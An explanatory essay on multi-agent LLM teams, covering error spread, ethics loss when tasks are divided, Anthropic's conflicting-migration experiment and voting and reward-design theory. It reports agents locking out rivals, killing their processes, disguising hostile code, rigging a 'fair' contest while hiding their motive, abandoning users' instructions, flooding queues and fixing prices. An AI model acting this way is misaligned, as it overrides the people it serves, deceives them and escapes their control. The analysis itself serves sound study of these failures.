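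The types of failure also depend on how the team is set up. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the teams behind MAST share an orchestrator and a workspace. The paper's own list of failures, for teams in which each agent keeps its context private, has no counterpart to step repetition, loss of conversation history or conversation reset, which together make up about a fifth of the failures in the table. It instead includes problems of delegation, such as "scope distortion", which the paper treats as a sharper form of disobeying the task specification.

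### Mistakes that the group does not correct

A team could recover from losses like these if its agents caught one another's mistakes. Pitre, Hou and colleagues examined how often they do in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). They ran 7,300 debates on questions about medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects, with agents exchanging answers in rounds. They built a taxonomy of failures from the 3,211 debates that went beyond one round and ended in a wrong answer.

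Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of these debates and faulty consensus in 83.4%. The first figure is expected to be high because the sample contains only debates that ended in a wrong answer, and a debate that recovered from its errors would seldom do so. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative, since the model that labelled the errors did not know how each debate had ended. Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning mistakes were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but a wrong reading of the question persisted through the discussion in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

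When agents adopt a wrong reading early, at the interpretation stage, more discussion usually leaves it in place. Majorities that began with the wrong answer kept it about twice as often as they corrected it. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, nor did assigning roles. A hierarchy made agents switch between answers less but did not make them right more often. Letting agents look up evidence helped most, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

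These were debates among open-weight models, some of them small, and the agents did not divide a job or share files. Teams that build on each other's work face a further problem, because a mistake can become the foundation for the next agent's work. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in the way epidemiologists model a disease. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ relies on a certain false claim in round $t$. An agent that relies on it drops it with probability $\delta$ per round. Each agent $j$ whose messages reach $i$, and which itself relies on the claim, passes it on with probability $\beta$. Then

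$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$'s output goes into $i$'s context and 0 otherwise. While the claim is still rare, it spreads if $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$ and dies out if $\beta\rho(A) < \delta$. The quantity $\rho(A)$, the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections in absolute value, measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself.

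For four agents that all read one another's messages, $\rho(A)$ is 3. Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 0.37 and $\delta$ at 0.025 for a decentralised team. With these values, $\beta\rho(A)$ is 1.11, more than forty times $\delta$, and the error initially doubles in every round. However, the rule can be wrong about a strictly one-way chain. No message returns in such a chain, so $\rho(A)$ is zero and the rule predicts that errors die out, but an error by the first agent can still reach the last.

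To test the model, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the instructions of the agent that received the task. In five of six popular frameworks, every agent came to rely on it, including in teams with a designated reviewer. This result probably overstates the danger from an ordinary mistake, because models learn in training to give such instructions special weight. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim as a normal message, it usually reached the final product in fewer than one run in eight.

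How far a mistake spread depended heavily on where it started. In a team built with the LangGraph framework, an error planted in the central agent reached all the agents, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7% of them. A central agent can therefore filter out the workers' mistakes, but it passes its own on to the whole team. The shoe shop's planner is a central agent, so the team receives its narrow reading of "customer data" as authoritative.

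Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections take more work, since later steps build on the error. That seems likely, but their measure counts the faulty material produced before the correction, which would increase with any delay, even if the repair were easy. It rose from 1.0 rounds' worth for a correction at step 2 to 3.9 for one at step 6.

### Teams that achieve more and respect fewer limits

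A team of agents might respect the limits that models such as Claude learn in training, even if nobody passes those limits on. Shen and colleagues tested this by giving the same twelve tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. The agents in each team had a stated common goal and no conflicting instructions.

In ten tasks, agents working as a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. Each task was based on a large enforcement action by a different US federal agency, so a profitable but unlawful answer was always available. The agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and they communicated by email. In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a software job into tickets, and coding agents completed them and approved one another's work. One team built a news recommender, using data in which false stories drew more views. The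 other wrote a policy for treating suspected sepsis in intensive care, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Seven language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and, separately, for adherence to the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude. For the software, the researchers ran the code and measured either views and misinformation or costs and missed cases. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the single consultant the list of roles and had it simulate a discussion among them before writing, and they gave the single coder extra iterations.

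With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals, but single agents led by 2.92 points in adherence on the consultancy tasks. Part of that lead came from refusals, which were more common among single agents and received the highest scores. With refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know where a proposal came from also scored the single agents higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.38 for the teams on a scale from 0 to 1, but they rated only 74 proposals, with one rater for each.

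The business scores deserve more caution because proposals lost points under the grading instructions for addressing a different or more ethical problem than the client's. Some of the trade-off between business and ethics is therefore built into the scoring.

One client, a bank, wanted 25% more profit from consumer lending. It noted that its best customers, who extended their loans and paid late fees, were often poor or from minorities. The single agent refused to target these people and proposed fairer products, scoring 2 for business and 7 for adherence. The team proposed to seek out districts with household incomes below $45,000, steer borrowers into repeated refinancing and prepare documents to defend the plan to regulators. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for adherence.

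The team arguably served this client's stated wishes better than the single agent did. It dropped the model developer's limit, not the client's, so the average gap does not directly measure how much less faithful the team was to the user.

The news task comes closer to that, because the user asked for more than five million views but also set a limit, with misinformation to stay below 5% of the top 50 articles. In one run, the team's documentation still listed minimising misinformation as a goal, but gave the target as below 20%. A different agent wrote the ranking code, which put the articles most likely to be false at the top. Misinformation made up 88% of the recommendations, compared with 20% when a single agent did the same task. The single agent also exceeded the limit, but its code penalised false stories.

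The ranking rule would make sense in a tool that lists suspect articles for moderators, and the team's documentation describes the software partly as a misinformation detector. The coding agent may have done its part correctly for the wrong purpose. Shen and colleagues say that neither agent could see the other's work, but their coding agents had access to a shared codebase. More likely, either agent could have opened the other's file, but its ticket gave it no reason to.

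Shen and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. The first is that the task was divided. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did the work without raising any. If a ticket or role did not include a limit, the limit tended to be lost. The second is that agents that noticed a problem failed to stop it. In the consultancy, other agents ignored the objectors' emails and then stopped writing to them, so the agent that drafted the final proposal heard mainly from those willing to go along with the plan. Other objectors softened their objections into caveats, and the proposal kept the harmful plan with an added paragraph on compliance.

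Shen and colleagues state that simple review-based fixes did not close the gap, although they report no figures for these. In their transcripts, reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and approved the ticket, which may explain why. In one run, an agent that had written a balanced ranking algorithm approved a colleague's script that maximised misinformation, without mentioning the contradiction. A reviewer that checks work against the ticket cannot restore a limit that the ticket left out. Shen and colleagues also suspect that agents check their own work less when they expect a reviewer to do it, which is plausible but untested in their study.

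The user's task can also be lost in centralised systems. In the software teams, managers divided the work. Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, some flat, some hierarchical and some organised around a hub. The structure made little difference to the gap, and hierarchies scored slightly lower on both business and ethics.

The choice of model mattered much more. With Claude Opus 4.5, the adherence penalty for working as a team (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.142 in the news task, because the newer model improved single agents and teams equally. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap between single agents and teams. GPT-4.1 scored low on adherence with or without a team, and teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to format their emails properly. The study establishes that well-behaved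 agents can form a badly behaved team, but not that they usually do. All five models date from 2025, so the study can't establish how large the effect is today.

### When every agent is right and the team is wrong

In the bank example, at least some agents did something objectionable. A team can also fail when every agent decides correctly given what it knows. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) sets out when such failure is unavoidable.

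Suppose an agent sees $y$, which includes its instructions, messages and files. Several situations $x$ might lie behind what it sees. Write $W(y)$ for the set of those situations and $C(x)$ for the actions that are acceptable in situation $x$. The agent can be sure of acting acceptably only if some action is acceptable in all of them:

$$\bigcap_{x \in W(y)} C(x) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } y.$$

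If there are $k$ possible situations and no action is acceptable in more than one of them, the agent can guarantee at most a $1/k$ probability of acting acceptably, by choosing at random.

The third agent in the shoe shop has an order file but no instruction about whether to use it. The owner may have ruled the file out, or she may expect the agent to use it. If each case requires a different action, the agent can only guess. But if it can ask her, or if a report based on monthly totals would satisfy her in either case, it has a safe choice. A designer can therefore sometimes avoid the problem by giving agents an acceptable way to stop and ask.

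The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions and is mainly useful for diagnosis. Agents that only talk among themselves cannot discover a fact that none of them has, however long they reason. In one of Heng's tests, three teams changed, reverted and reapplied a shared setting, and the model had to work out the current version. It solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. When Heng hid that event, longer reasoning, voting and splitting into roles each solved 12 to 17, about as many as guessing between three options would. Adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought the score back to 40. In the shoe shop, by contrast, the first agent knew the limit, so better communication could have prevented the failure.

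This kind of failure can happen even when agents have full information. Suppose three agents are planning the conference from the earlier example. The venue and catering agents agree that lunch comes before the panel. The venue and speaker agents agree that the panel comes before the keynote. The speaker and catering agents agree that the keynote comes before lunch. Each agreement is reasonable, but no timetable can satisfy all three, and checking the agents two at a time will never reveal the clash. Heng found the same pattern when agents with different views merged vocabularies under a rule that names must be unique. Nine of 40 merges left a clash that no pairwise check detected, but a check across the whole network allowed all nine to be removed.

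Shared budgets fail in a similar way. Heng gave a planner, an executor and a verifier a joint allowance of 20 command runs. Each agent had good reasons for its own runs, but together they exceeded the limit in all five trials, using about three times the allowance. When the agents were shown the running total, they still exceeded the limit in four trials out of five. No agent, including the planner, had the job of refusing the twenty-first run. When the surrounding program counted the runs and blocked any beyond the limit, the team stayed within its allowance, and average progress on the task did not fall.

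Five trials is a small sample, and Heng has promised the code and records but not yet released them. The remedy also works better for some limits than for others. A program can easily enforce a limit of 20. It could also lock the shoe shop's order histories, but only after somebody had decided that they count as customer data, and the first agent got that decision wrong.

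## What happens when agents are given conflicting instructions

Better communication could have saved the shoe shop's report, but it isn't enough when the requests themselves conflict, as Alice's and Bob's did over the login code.

Conflicting instructions can also come from one person. Suppose a manager tells one agent to rewrite a program in Go, then changes her mind and tells a second agent to rewrite it in Rust, but forgets to cancel the first instruction. The agents could resolve the conflict by asking her which language she wants. If two managers of equal rank had given those instructions, asking them would only produce two different answers.

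### Three agents, one backend

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model a machine each and told them to migrate a shared backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, from Python to another language. The backend was on a fourth machine. One copy was told to move it to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

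Agents running on every model soon concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. The mistake is understandable, because an agent that installs a Rust version and later finds a Go version in its place can't easily tell whether an intruder replaced it or another agent was following instructions. But before checking their guess, the agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised hostile code as another agent's work.

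Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. In a resolution by *force*, one agent locked the others out. In one by *passivity*, all but one of the agents refused to continue. In a *truce*, all three agreed to stand down or settle the matter another way. The remaining episodes ended without a resolution.

| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens unsettled after four hours |
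| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in some cases by force first and then by truce |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | More truces than any other model except Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% truces, some of them after a lockout |

Newer models clearly did better than the two oldest, but truces did not consistently become more common as models became more capable. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's commentary on the forum LessWrong, cites Sonnet 5's second place as evidence. Anthropic adds that its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. The 98% therefore counts how episodes ended and reflects little of the damage done before then. On a live service, a lockout could have cut off customers before the agents reached a truce.

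The percentages also don't show how often agents fight in ordinary use. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment, points out that the researchers deliberately assigned contradictory tasks and gave the agents full administrator rights. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test, but it doesn't describe the case. All three agents in each episode also ran on the same model, which may have made it easier for them to understand and accept one another's proposals, so agents from three different companies might do worse.

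### A contest in place of the users' instructions

In many of the truces, the agents removed their hostile code, explained the conflict in writing and asked for a human to step in. They seem to have had no better option at that point, since none of them had the authority to choose a language for everybody.

In several episodes with Mythos 5, however, the agents made the choice themselves. They agreed to compare how well the application performed in each language and to let the winner have the codebase. In one episode, the Rust agent proposed an objective test after working out that Rust would probably win. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself not to look as if it was looking for a favourable metric. Rust did win, and the Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result, giving up the codebase and abandoning their users' instructions.

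The contest gave the group the system objective $G$ it had lacked, which was the performance of the finished application. The agents stopped undoing one another's work, so the group became coherent. But no user had asked for the fastest application. A user may ask for Go because her staff know it, and a faster program that they can't maintain is of little use to her. Two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for, because of a procedure they hadn't agreed to and probably didn't know about.

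The Rust user got what he wanted. His agent was arguably the only one that stayed loyal, although it did so by steering the others towards a test that favoured its side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* argues that developers have largely neglected this kind of loyalty, because they train and measure agents mostly on serving the person they are talking to. An agent that negotiates for someone must also protect that person from the other party, even when that party is polite and its proposal sounds fair.

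The losing agents have a partial defence, because an endless fight would have left all three users without a working backend, and one in the wrong language may be better than none. But a performance contest requires working versions to compare, so the agents could have sent those versions and the results to the users and let them choose. Anthropic counts both a contest like this one and a request for human help as truces, so the 98% figure also doesn't measure how often the users got to decide.

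Designers could easily overcorrect for either failure. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that agents that cling to their assigned goal may take extreme action to achieve it, while agents that defer to a group may join in whatever the group is doing. OpenAI believes that training its models to work under an orchestrator helped make its agents defer to one another when they attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. An agent can avoid both extremes if its designer allows it to pause. It can then leave the shared backend alone and tell its user about the conflict without abandoning the user's instruction.

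### A queue that everybody floods

Instructions can also interfere with each other without contradicting each other. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they quickly set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

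No agent has to be hostile for this to happen. Suppose the system has room for $C$ jobs and accepts requests at random. If agent $i$ sends $r_i$ requests, it can expect to get

$$C \cdot \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}$$

jobs through. Two agents that send equally many requests get half the places each. If one of them doubles its requests, its share rises to two thirds. If the other then does the same, they are back to half each and the system has twice the traffic to deal with. As long as requests cost the sender nothing, each agent gains by sending more, whatever the others do.

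The figures show that the agents wasted a huge number of requests, but not how much work they lost, because Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs an orderly queue would have completed. The figures also come from a single run.

A common rule is much easier to find here than in the dispute over languages, because a limit on requests could leave every user better off. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on such rules, but says its success would depend on their prompts and on how inclined the model is to cooperate. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends building quotas into the surrounding system instead. Quotas seem better for a queue, since a program can count requests reliably and agents may agree on things that hurt outsiders, as Anthropic's agents did when they fixed prices in a simulated market.

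### When majorities go round in circles

A quota would not have helped the three users who each wanted a different language. A vote would have ended in a three-way tie if each user had voted for the language they asked for. Suppose instead that three principals, Ana, Ben and Carla, rank all the languages.

| Principal | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
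| Ben | Go | TypeScript | Rust |
| Carla | TypeScript | Rust | Go |

Ana and Carla prefer Rust to Go, so Rust beats Go by two votes to one. Ana and Ben prefer Go to TypeScript, so Go beats TypeScript. But Ben and Carla prefer TypeScript to Rust, so TypeScript beats Rust. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each principal's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century.

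No objective function can represent this majority. It would need to satisfy

$$G(\text{Rust}) > G(\text{Go}) > G(\text{TypeScript}) > G(\text{Rust}),$$

which would make the score for Rust greater than itself. An agent that tried to follow the majority could also go on migrating the backend forever, with two of the three principals in favour of every change.

Voting in stages produces a winner, but the order of the votes determines which one. If the principals first choose between Rust and Go, Rust wins and then loses to TypeScript. If they start with Go and TypeScript, Go wins and then loses to Rust. Whichever language stays out of the first vote wins the second, so an agent that sets the order can choose the result without voting. The Rust agent had a similar advantage when it proposed the terms of the contest.

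Three principals can rank three languages in $6^3 = 216$ ways, and only 12 of those, about 6%, produce a majority cycle. Majorities also don't cycle if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a single scale and every principal likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Preferences over three conference budgets will often be single-peaked, and with three principals the middle one of their favourites wins. Morreau (2014) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the three rankings in Condorcet's paradox can't all be single-peaked, however the options are arranged along a line.

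A single principal can have the same problem. If Ana ranks the languages separately by speed, cost and how well her staff know them, and prefers one language to another when it ranks higher on two of the three, her preferences may be circular.

### What Arrow's theorem demands

It is natural to hope that some cleverer voting rule would avoid all this. In work first published in 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow considered every rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists his requirements:

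- *Social ordering*: the result ranks the options and never contains a cycle.
- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for any rankings the individuals might have.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is nobody whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the individuals rank those two.

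Arrow proved that no rule meets all five requirements when there are at least three options. Any rule that builds $G$ from the principals' rankings alone must therefore give up one requirement, and majority voting gives up the social ordering.

A points system violates independence. Suppose five principals each give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three rank Rust first, Go second and TypeScript third. The other two rank Go first, Rust second and TypeScript third. Rust wins by 8 points to 7. If the two Go supporters move Rust below TypeScript, Go wins by 7 points to 6, even though every principal still ranks Rust and Go in the same order.

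The two Go supporters therefore have a reason to lie about their second choice. Gibbard's theorem shows that any deterministic voting rule that can select at least three options and has no dictator will sometimes reward a dishonest vote. An agent that collects preferences from several people or their agents therefore can't assume that the reports are honest.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to discourage people from misleading an agent that serves several of them. The people first do some of the work themselves, and the agent infers their preferences from what they do. If enough of each person's reward depends on their own work, misleading the agent isn't worth the reward they would lose, so their work reveals what they want. By the same reasoning, the programming language a team already uses may be better evidence of its preference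 than its vote. This method only works for choices where people have something of their own at stake before the agent acts.

### What Harsanyi's theorem demands

Rankings leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. Ana might find Go almost as good as Rust, while Ben might hate everything except Go. John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem uses this extra information, which comes from people's choices between gambles. Suppose Ana gives Rust a utility of 1 and TypeScript a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between getting Go for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of Rust and a 10% chance of TypeScript, her utility for Go is 0.9.

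Harsanyi assumed that each individual ranks gambles by expected utility, that the group does so too, and that the group agrees with the individuals whenever they are unanimous. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs, apart from a constant:

$$G(x) = \sum_i w_i U_i(x) + c.$$

This is the form that Yang and colleagues used for an assistant with several users. With equal weights, it can break the cycle.

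| Principal | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Ben | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Carla | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Go wins, but the result depends on the weights. If Carla's weight doubles, TypeScript gets 2.2, Rust 2.0 and Go 1.9. Equal weights are not neutral either. Running Carla's utilities from 0 to 2 would leave her choices between gambles unchanged, but it would have the same effect as doubling her weight. A designer who puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 has decided that the gap between best and worst matters equally to all three.

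Writing $G$ this way therefore requires a utility function for every principal and a set of weights, and the theorem provides neither. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that the economist Amartya Sen considered Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics. His main objection was that these utilities describe how people rank gambles, and Harsanyi did not establish that they measure how well off people are. This may not matter to a designer who only wants to respect the principals' choices, but it is a problem for one who wants to know which user would suffer most from the wrong language.

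Following unanimous preferences only approximately also does little to help a designer avoid weighting the members' utilities. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if a group violates the unanimity conditions by at most a small amount, its utility stays within half that amount of a weighted sum.

Fixed weights are not appropriate when the principals disagree about facts as well as values. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers an agent that acts over time for people with different beliefs. Unless the agent shifts priority towards those whose predictions come true, some other policy would be better for one of them and no worse for the others, judged by each person's own expectations. Suppose Ana thinks a Rust prototype has a 90% chance of passing its tests, Ben thinks it has a 30% chance, and they start with equal weights. If it passes, Ana's weight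 becomes three times Ben's. If it fails, Ben's becomes seven times hers. Both can accept this beforehand because each expects to gain from it, though whoever is wrong may well regret the deal.

### Ways to decide when principals disagree

The simplest option is to *rank the principals*. If Ana's instructions take priority over Ben's, and Ben's over Carla's, the agents always know whose to follow. In Arrow's terms this makes Ana a dictator, but the arrangement is ordinary in companies. In Yang and colleagues' example, few people would expect an engineer to overrule the chief executive on whether to halt development. When a principal contradicts herself, the equivalent rule is that her latest instruction replaces the earlier ones.

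Agents also need to know who gave each instruction. In the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested, messages from all users reached the model in a single user role, distinguished only by labels in the text. Enforcing a ranking of those users therefore depends on the model reading the labels correctly. When the instructions come from separate companies, there is usually no ranking to enforce.

Principals of equal standing can *bargain*, directly or through their agents. This can work where voting fails, because the parties can add options. They might split the backend into three services and write each in a different language, or one of them might give way in return for something else. Without new options, there may be no deal they would all accept. If Ana, Ben and Carla each consider their third choice no better than leaving the backend in Python, no single language makes all three better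 off.

An agent that bargains needs to know what else its principal would accept and what it may concede. The agents in the contest had received only a target language. Bargaining also favours the agent that can do best without an agreement. An agent that can lock the others out has little reason to compromise, so the designer has to remove that power before any negotiation can be fair.

The remaining option is to *refer the conflict to a human*. This is nearly always right when one person gave both instructions. With several principals, it doesn't by itself settle the disagreement, and Ana, Ben and Carla could get stuck in the same cycle in a meeting. But they can explain their reasons, change their minds and accept a compromise on their own behalf, which their agents can't do for them without permission.

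Referring a conflict to a person takes time, and people use agents partly so that work can go on without them. Anthropic presents this as a tension between autonomy and oversight. An agent often loses little time, though, because it can keep working in a separate copy of the code while it waits for an answer. Some Mythos agents locked out their rivals first and made peace later, so it would be unwise to rely on agents alone to notice a conflict early enough. A program that halts the work when two agents keep overwriting the same files would be a simple safeguard.

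## Rewards that make each agent serve the whole system

Even after the principals have agreed on a written system objective $G$, the designer still has to decide what each agent should pursue, because an agent controls only its own actions and may not see how the whole system is doing. Wolpert and Tumer posed this problem for reinforcement-learning programs. A designer can choose the aims of these programs from scratch, whereas a regulator of companies can only add penalties to the aims people already have.

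### Three testers and two modules

Three agents are testing a program with two modules, and each agent has time for one module. Module A is worth 10 points to the user if at least one agent tests it, and module B is worth 2. A second tester adds nothing, so the best possible $G$ is 12, with both modules tested.

An obvious reward is the value of the module an agent tests. Testing A then earns an agent 10 and testing B earns it 2, so all three test A and $G$ is 10. Dividing each module's value equally among its testers lowers the reward for a crowded module, but $G$ is still 10, because three agents on A get 3.33 each, which is more than the 2 that any of them would get by switching to B.

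The *difference reward* instead gives each agent the amount by which its work raises the total:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}).$$

Here $z$ is what all the agents do, and $z_{-i}$ is what they do without agent $i$'s contribution. When all three agents are on A, A would still be tested without any one of them, so each gets $10 - 10 = 0$. An agent that moves to B gets $12 - 10 = 2$, so one moves and $G$ rises to 12. The two agents left on A still get nothing, but neither can do better by moving, because B already has a tester.

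The table shows the choice facing one agent while the other two test A.

| Reward | For testing A | For testing B | What the agent does | Resulting $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of its own module | 10 | 2 | Stays on A | 10 |
| Equal share of that value | 3.33 | 2 | Stays on A | 10 |
| $G$ itself | 10 | 12 | Moves to B | 12 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 2 | Moves to B | 12 |

The agents do have to move one at a time. If all three notice at once that B is better, they all switch, and $G$ drops to 2. A is then worth 10 to any agent that tests it, so they all switch back. Agents that run on the same model are prone to switching together, as in Riedl's number game, so they need either a fixed order or some randomness in who moves.

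### Factored and learnable rewards

A set of rewards is *factored* if an agent that improves its own score never lowers $G$. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* gives a slightly stricter definition, in which an agent's reward and $G$ must rank that agent's options in the same order, whatever the others are doing. Rewarding agents with the value of their own module fails this test. If two agents are on A and one is on B, the one on B can raise its reward from 2 to 10 by joining the others, but this lowers $G$ from 12 to 10. Equal shares also fail, since the same move raises that agent's reward from 2 to 3.33.

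The difference reward passes because the term it subtracts does not depend on what agent $i$ does. If agent $i$ changes its action from $z_i$ to $z_i'$, that term cancels:

$$D_i(z_i', z_{-i}) - D_i(z_i, z_{-i}) = G(z_i', z_{-i}) - G(z_i, z_{-i}).$$

An agent therefore gains as much as the user does. For example, agents flooded Anthropic's job queue with requests. If the queue is full anyway, an agent that takes another's place adds nothing to the number of completed jobs. Its difference reward would be zero however many requests it sent, so it would have no reason to send more.

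Giving every agent $G$ itself is also factored, and for three agents it works just as well. The trouble comes in large groups. A reward is *learnable* if it responds mainly to the agent's own acts. The same paper measures this as a signal-to-noise ratio, which for two possible actions $a$ and $b$ comes to

$$\Lambda_i = \frac{\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[g_i \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[g_i \mid b]\,\bigr|}{\sqrt{\text{average variance of } g_i \text{ for a fixed action}}}.$$

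The numerator is the average effect of the agent's own choice on its reward. The denominator is how much the reward fluctuates for other reasons, mainly the other agents' choices.

Suppose 333 teams like the one above work on one large program, each with its own A and B, and every one of the 999 agents gets the total $G$ as its reward. If agents choose at random while they are learning, a team scores 10.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.3. The other 332 teams make $G$ fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 60. An agent whose two teammates are on A would raise $G$ by 2 if it moved to B, so $\Lambda_i$ is about 0.03. The agent would have to try each module about 7,000 times to bring the standard error of the comparison down to half the size of the effect. The difference reward subtracts the other teams' scores exactly, so the agent receives 0 for A and 2 for B the first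 time it tries each.

Rewarding agents with the value of their own module has the opposite weakness. This reward is perfectly learnable, because other agents' actions don't affect it, but an agent can increase it without helping the whole system. According to the paper, no set of rewards can in general be both factored and perfectly learnable for every agent. The difference reward is a compromise. An agent on B gets 2 if it is alone there and 0 if it isn't, so other agents on B still add some noise, but agents elsewhere in the program add none.

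### Choosing what to subtract

"Without agent $i$" can be defined in several ways, because a designer may subtract anything that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. The *wonderful life utility* subtracts the $G$ that would result if the agent's action were replaced with a fixed one, such as doing nothing. The *aristocrat utility* subtracts the average $G$ over all the actions the agent might have taken. For an agent whose teammates are both on A, that average is 11 if both options have equal weight. Staying then earns $-1$ and moving earns $+1$, so the options rank as before. Under some simplifying assumptions, the aristocrat utility is the most learnable reward of this kind.

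*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* compared these rewards in a simulation of faulty measuring devices, each with its own fixed error. Each device had an agent that decided whether to include it, and the aim was to choose a subset whose errors cancelled out as nearly as possible. When 100 agents all received $G$, they found it hard to learn and did worse than a simple search that tried new subsets and kept any improvement. Agents with the aristocrat utility did best. With 1,000 agents, their remaining error was up to twenty times smaller than that of the search.

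Larger groups have more devices to combine, so they should be able to reach smaller errors. Only agents with the aristocrat utility took real advantage of this. Those with the wonderful life utility, the closest match to $D_i$ as defined above, improved with size at about the same rate as random choice. A factored reward that removes some of the noise may therefore not be enough in a very large group. The test was also easy for this approach, because each agent had only two options and a short formula gave the exact $G$ for any combination.

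### What an equilibrium guarantees

Agents that keep adjusting to one another might never settle down. They are certain to settle in a *potential game*, which is a game with a single function $\Phi$, the potential, such that

$$g_i(z_i', z_{-i}) - g_i(z_i, z_{-i}) = \Phi(z_i', z_{-i}) - \Phi(z_i, z_{-i})$$

for every agent and every change of action. If agents move one at a time and only when they gain, $\Phi$ rises with each move. With finitely many combinations of actions it can't rise forever, so the agents must reach a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no agent can gain by changing only its own action.

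Difference rewards make a potential game with $\Phi = G$, so every move on the way to the equilibrium also helps the user. But agents in a potential game can also settle on a bad result. Equal shares, for example, produce a potential game with a different potential, to which a module worth $v$ with $k$ testers contributes $v(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k)$. This potential is 17 with two agents on A and one on B, and about 18.3 with all three on A. The agents therefore reliably move from the first arrangement to the second, which lowers $G$ from 12 to 10.

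The *price of anarchy* measures how bad an equilibrium can be. It is the best possible $G$ divided by $G$ at the worst equilibrium:

$$\text{PoA} = \frac{\max_z G(z)}{\min_{z \in \text{equilibria}} G(z)}.$$

For the three testers, it is $12/10 = 1.2$ under equal shares. Under the difference reward it is 1, because every equilibrium covers both modules.

The difference reward does not always do this well. Suppose a module C is worth 20, but only if all three agents test it together. Agents that have settled on A and B, with $G$ at 12, will not find it, because no agent gains by going to C alone. The price of anarchy is now $20/12$, or about 1.67, and if C were worth 1,200 it would be 100. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* explains geometrically that $G$ is highest along each agent's own axis at such an equilibrium, but may still rise if several agents move at once.

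For tasks with diminishing returns, every equilibrium under difference rewards reaches at least half of the best possible $G$. This holds if taking part never lowers $G$ and an agent adds no more when others are already at work than it would without them. No higher fraction can be guaranteed, as a small example shows. Suppose A and B are worth 10 each, the first agent can test either, and the second can test only A. If the first agent tests A, the second can add nothing and may as well stay idle. The first then gains nothing by switching to B, so $G$ stays at 10 when it could be 20.

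At an equilibrium under difference rewards, therefore, no single agent could improve $G$ by acting differently. But the plan may not be the best one, the agents may take a long time to find it, and $G$ may not describe what the user wanted.

### Language models trained on a joint reward

Researchers who train teams of language models have mostly chosen the simplest factored reward and given every agent the same score. In Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the training method is called MAGRPO. It has the team attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the average. If attempt $k$ out of $K$ earns a total reward $R^{(k)}$, its *advantage* is

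$$A^{(k)} = R^{(k)} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R^{(j)}.$$

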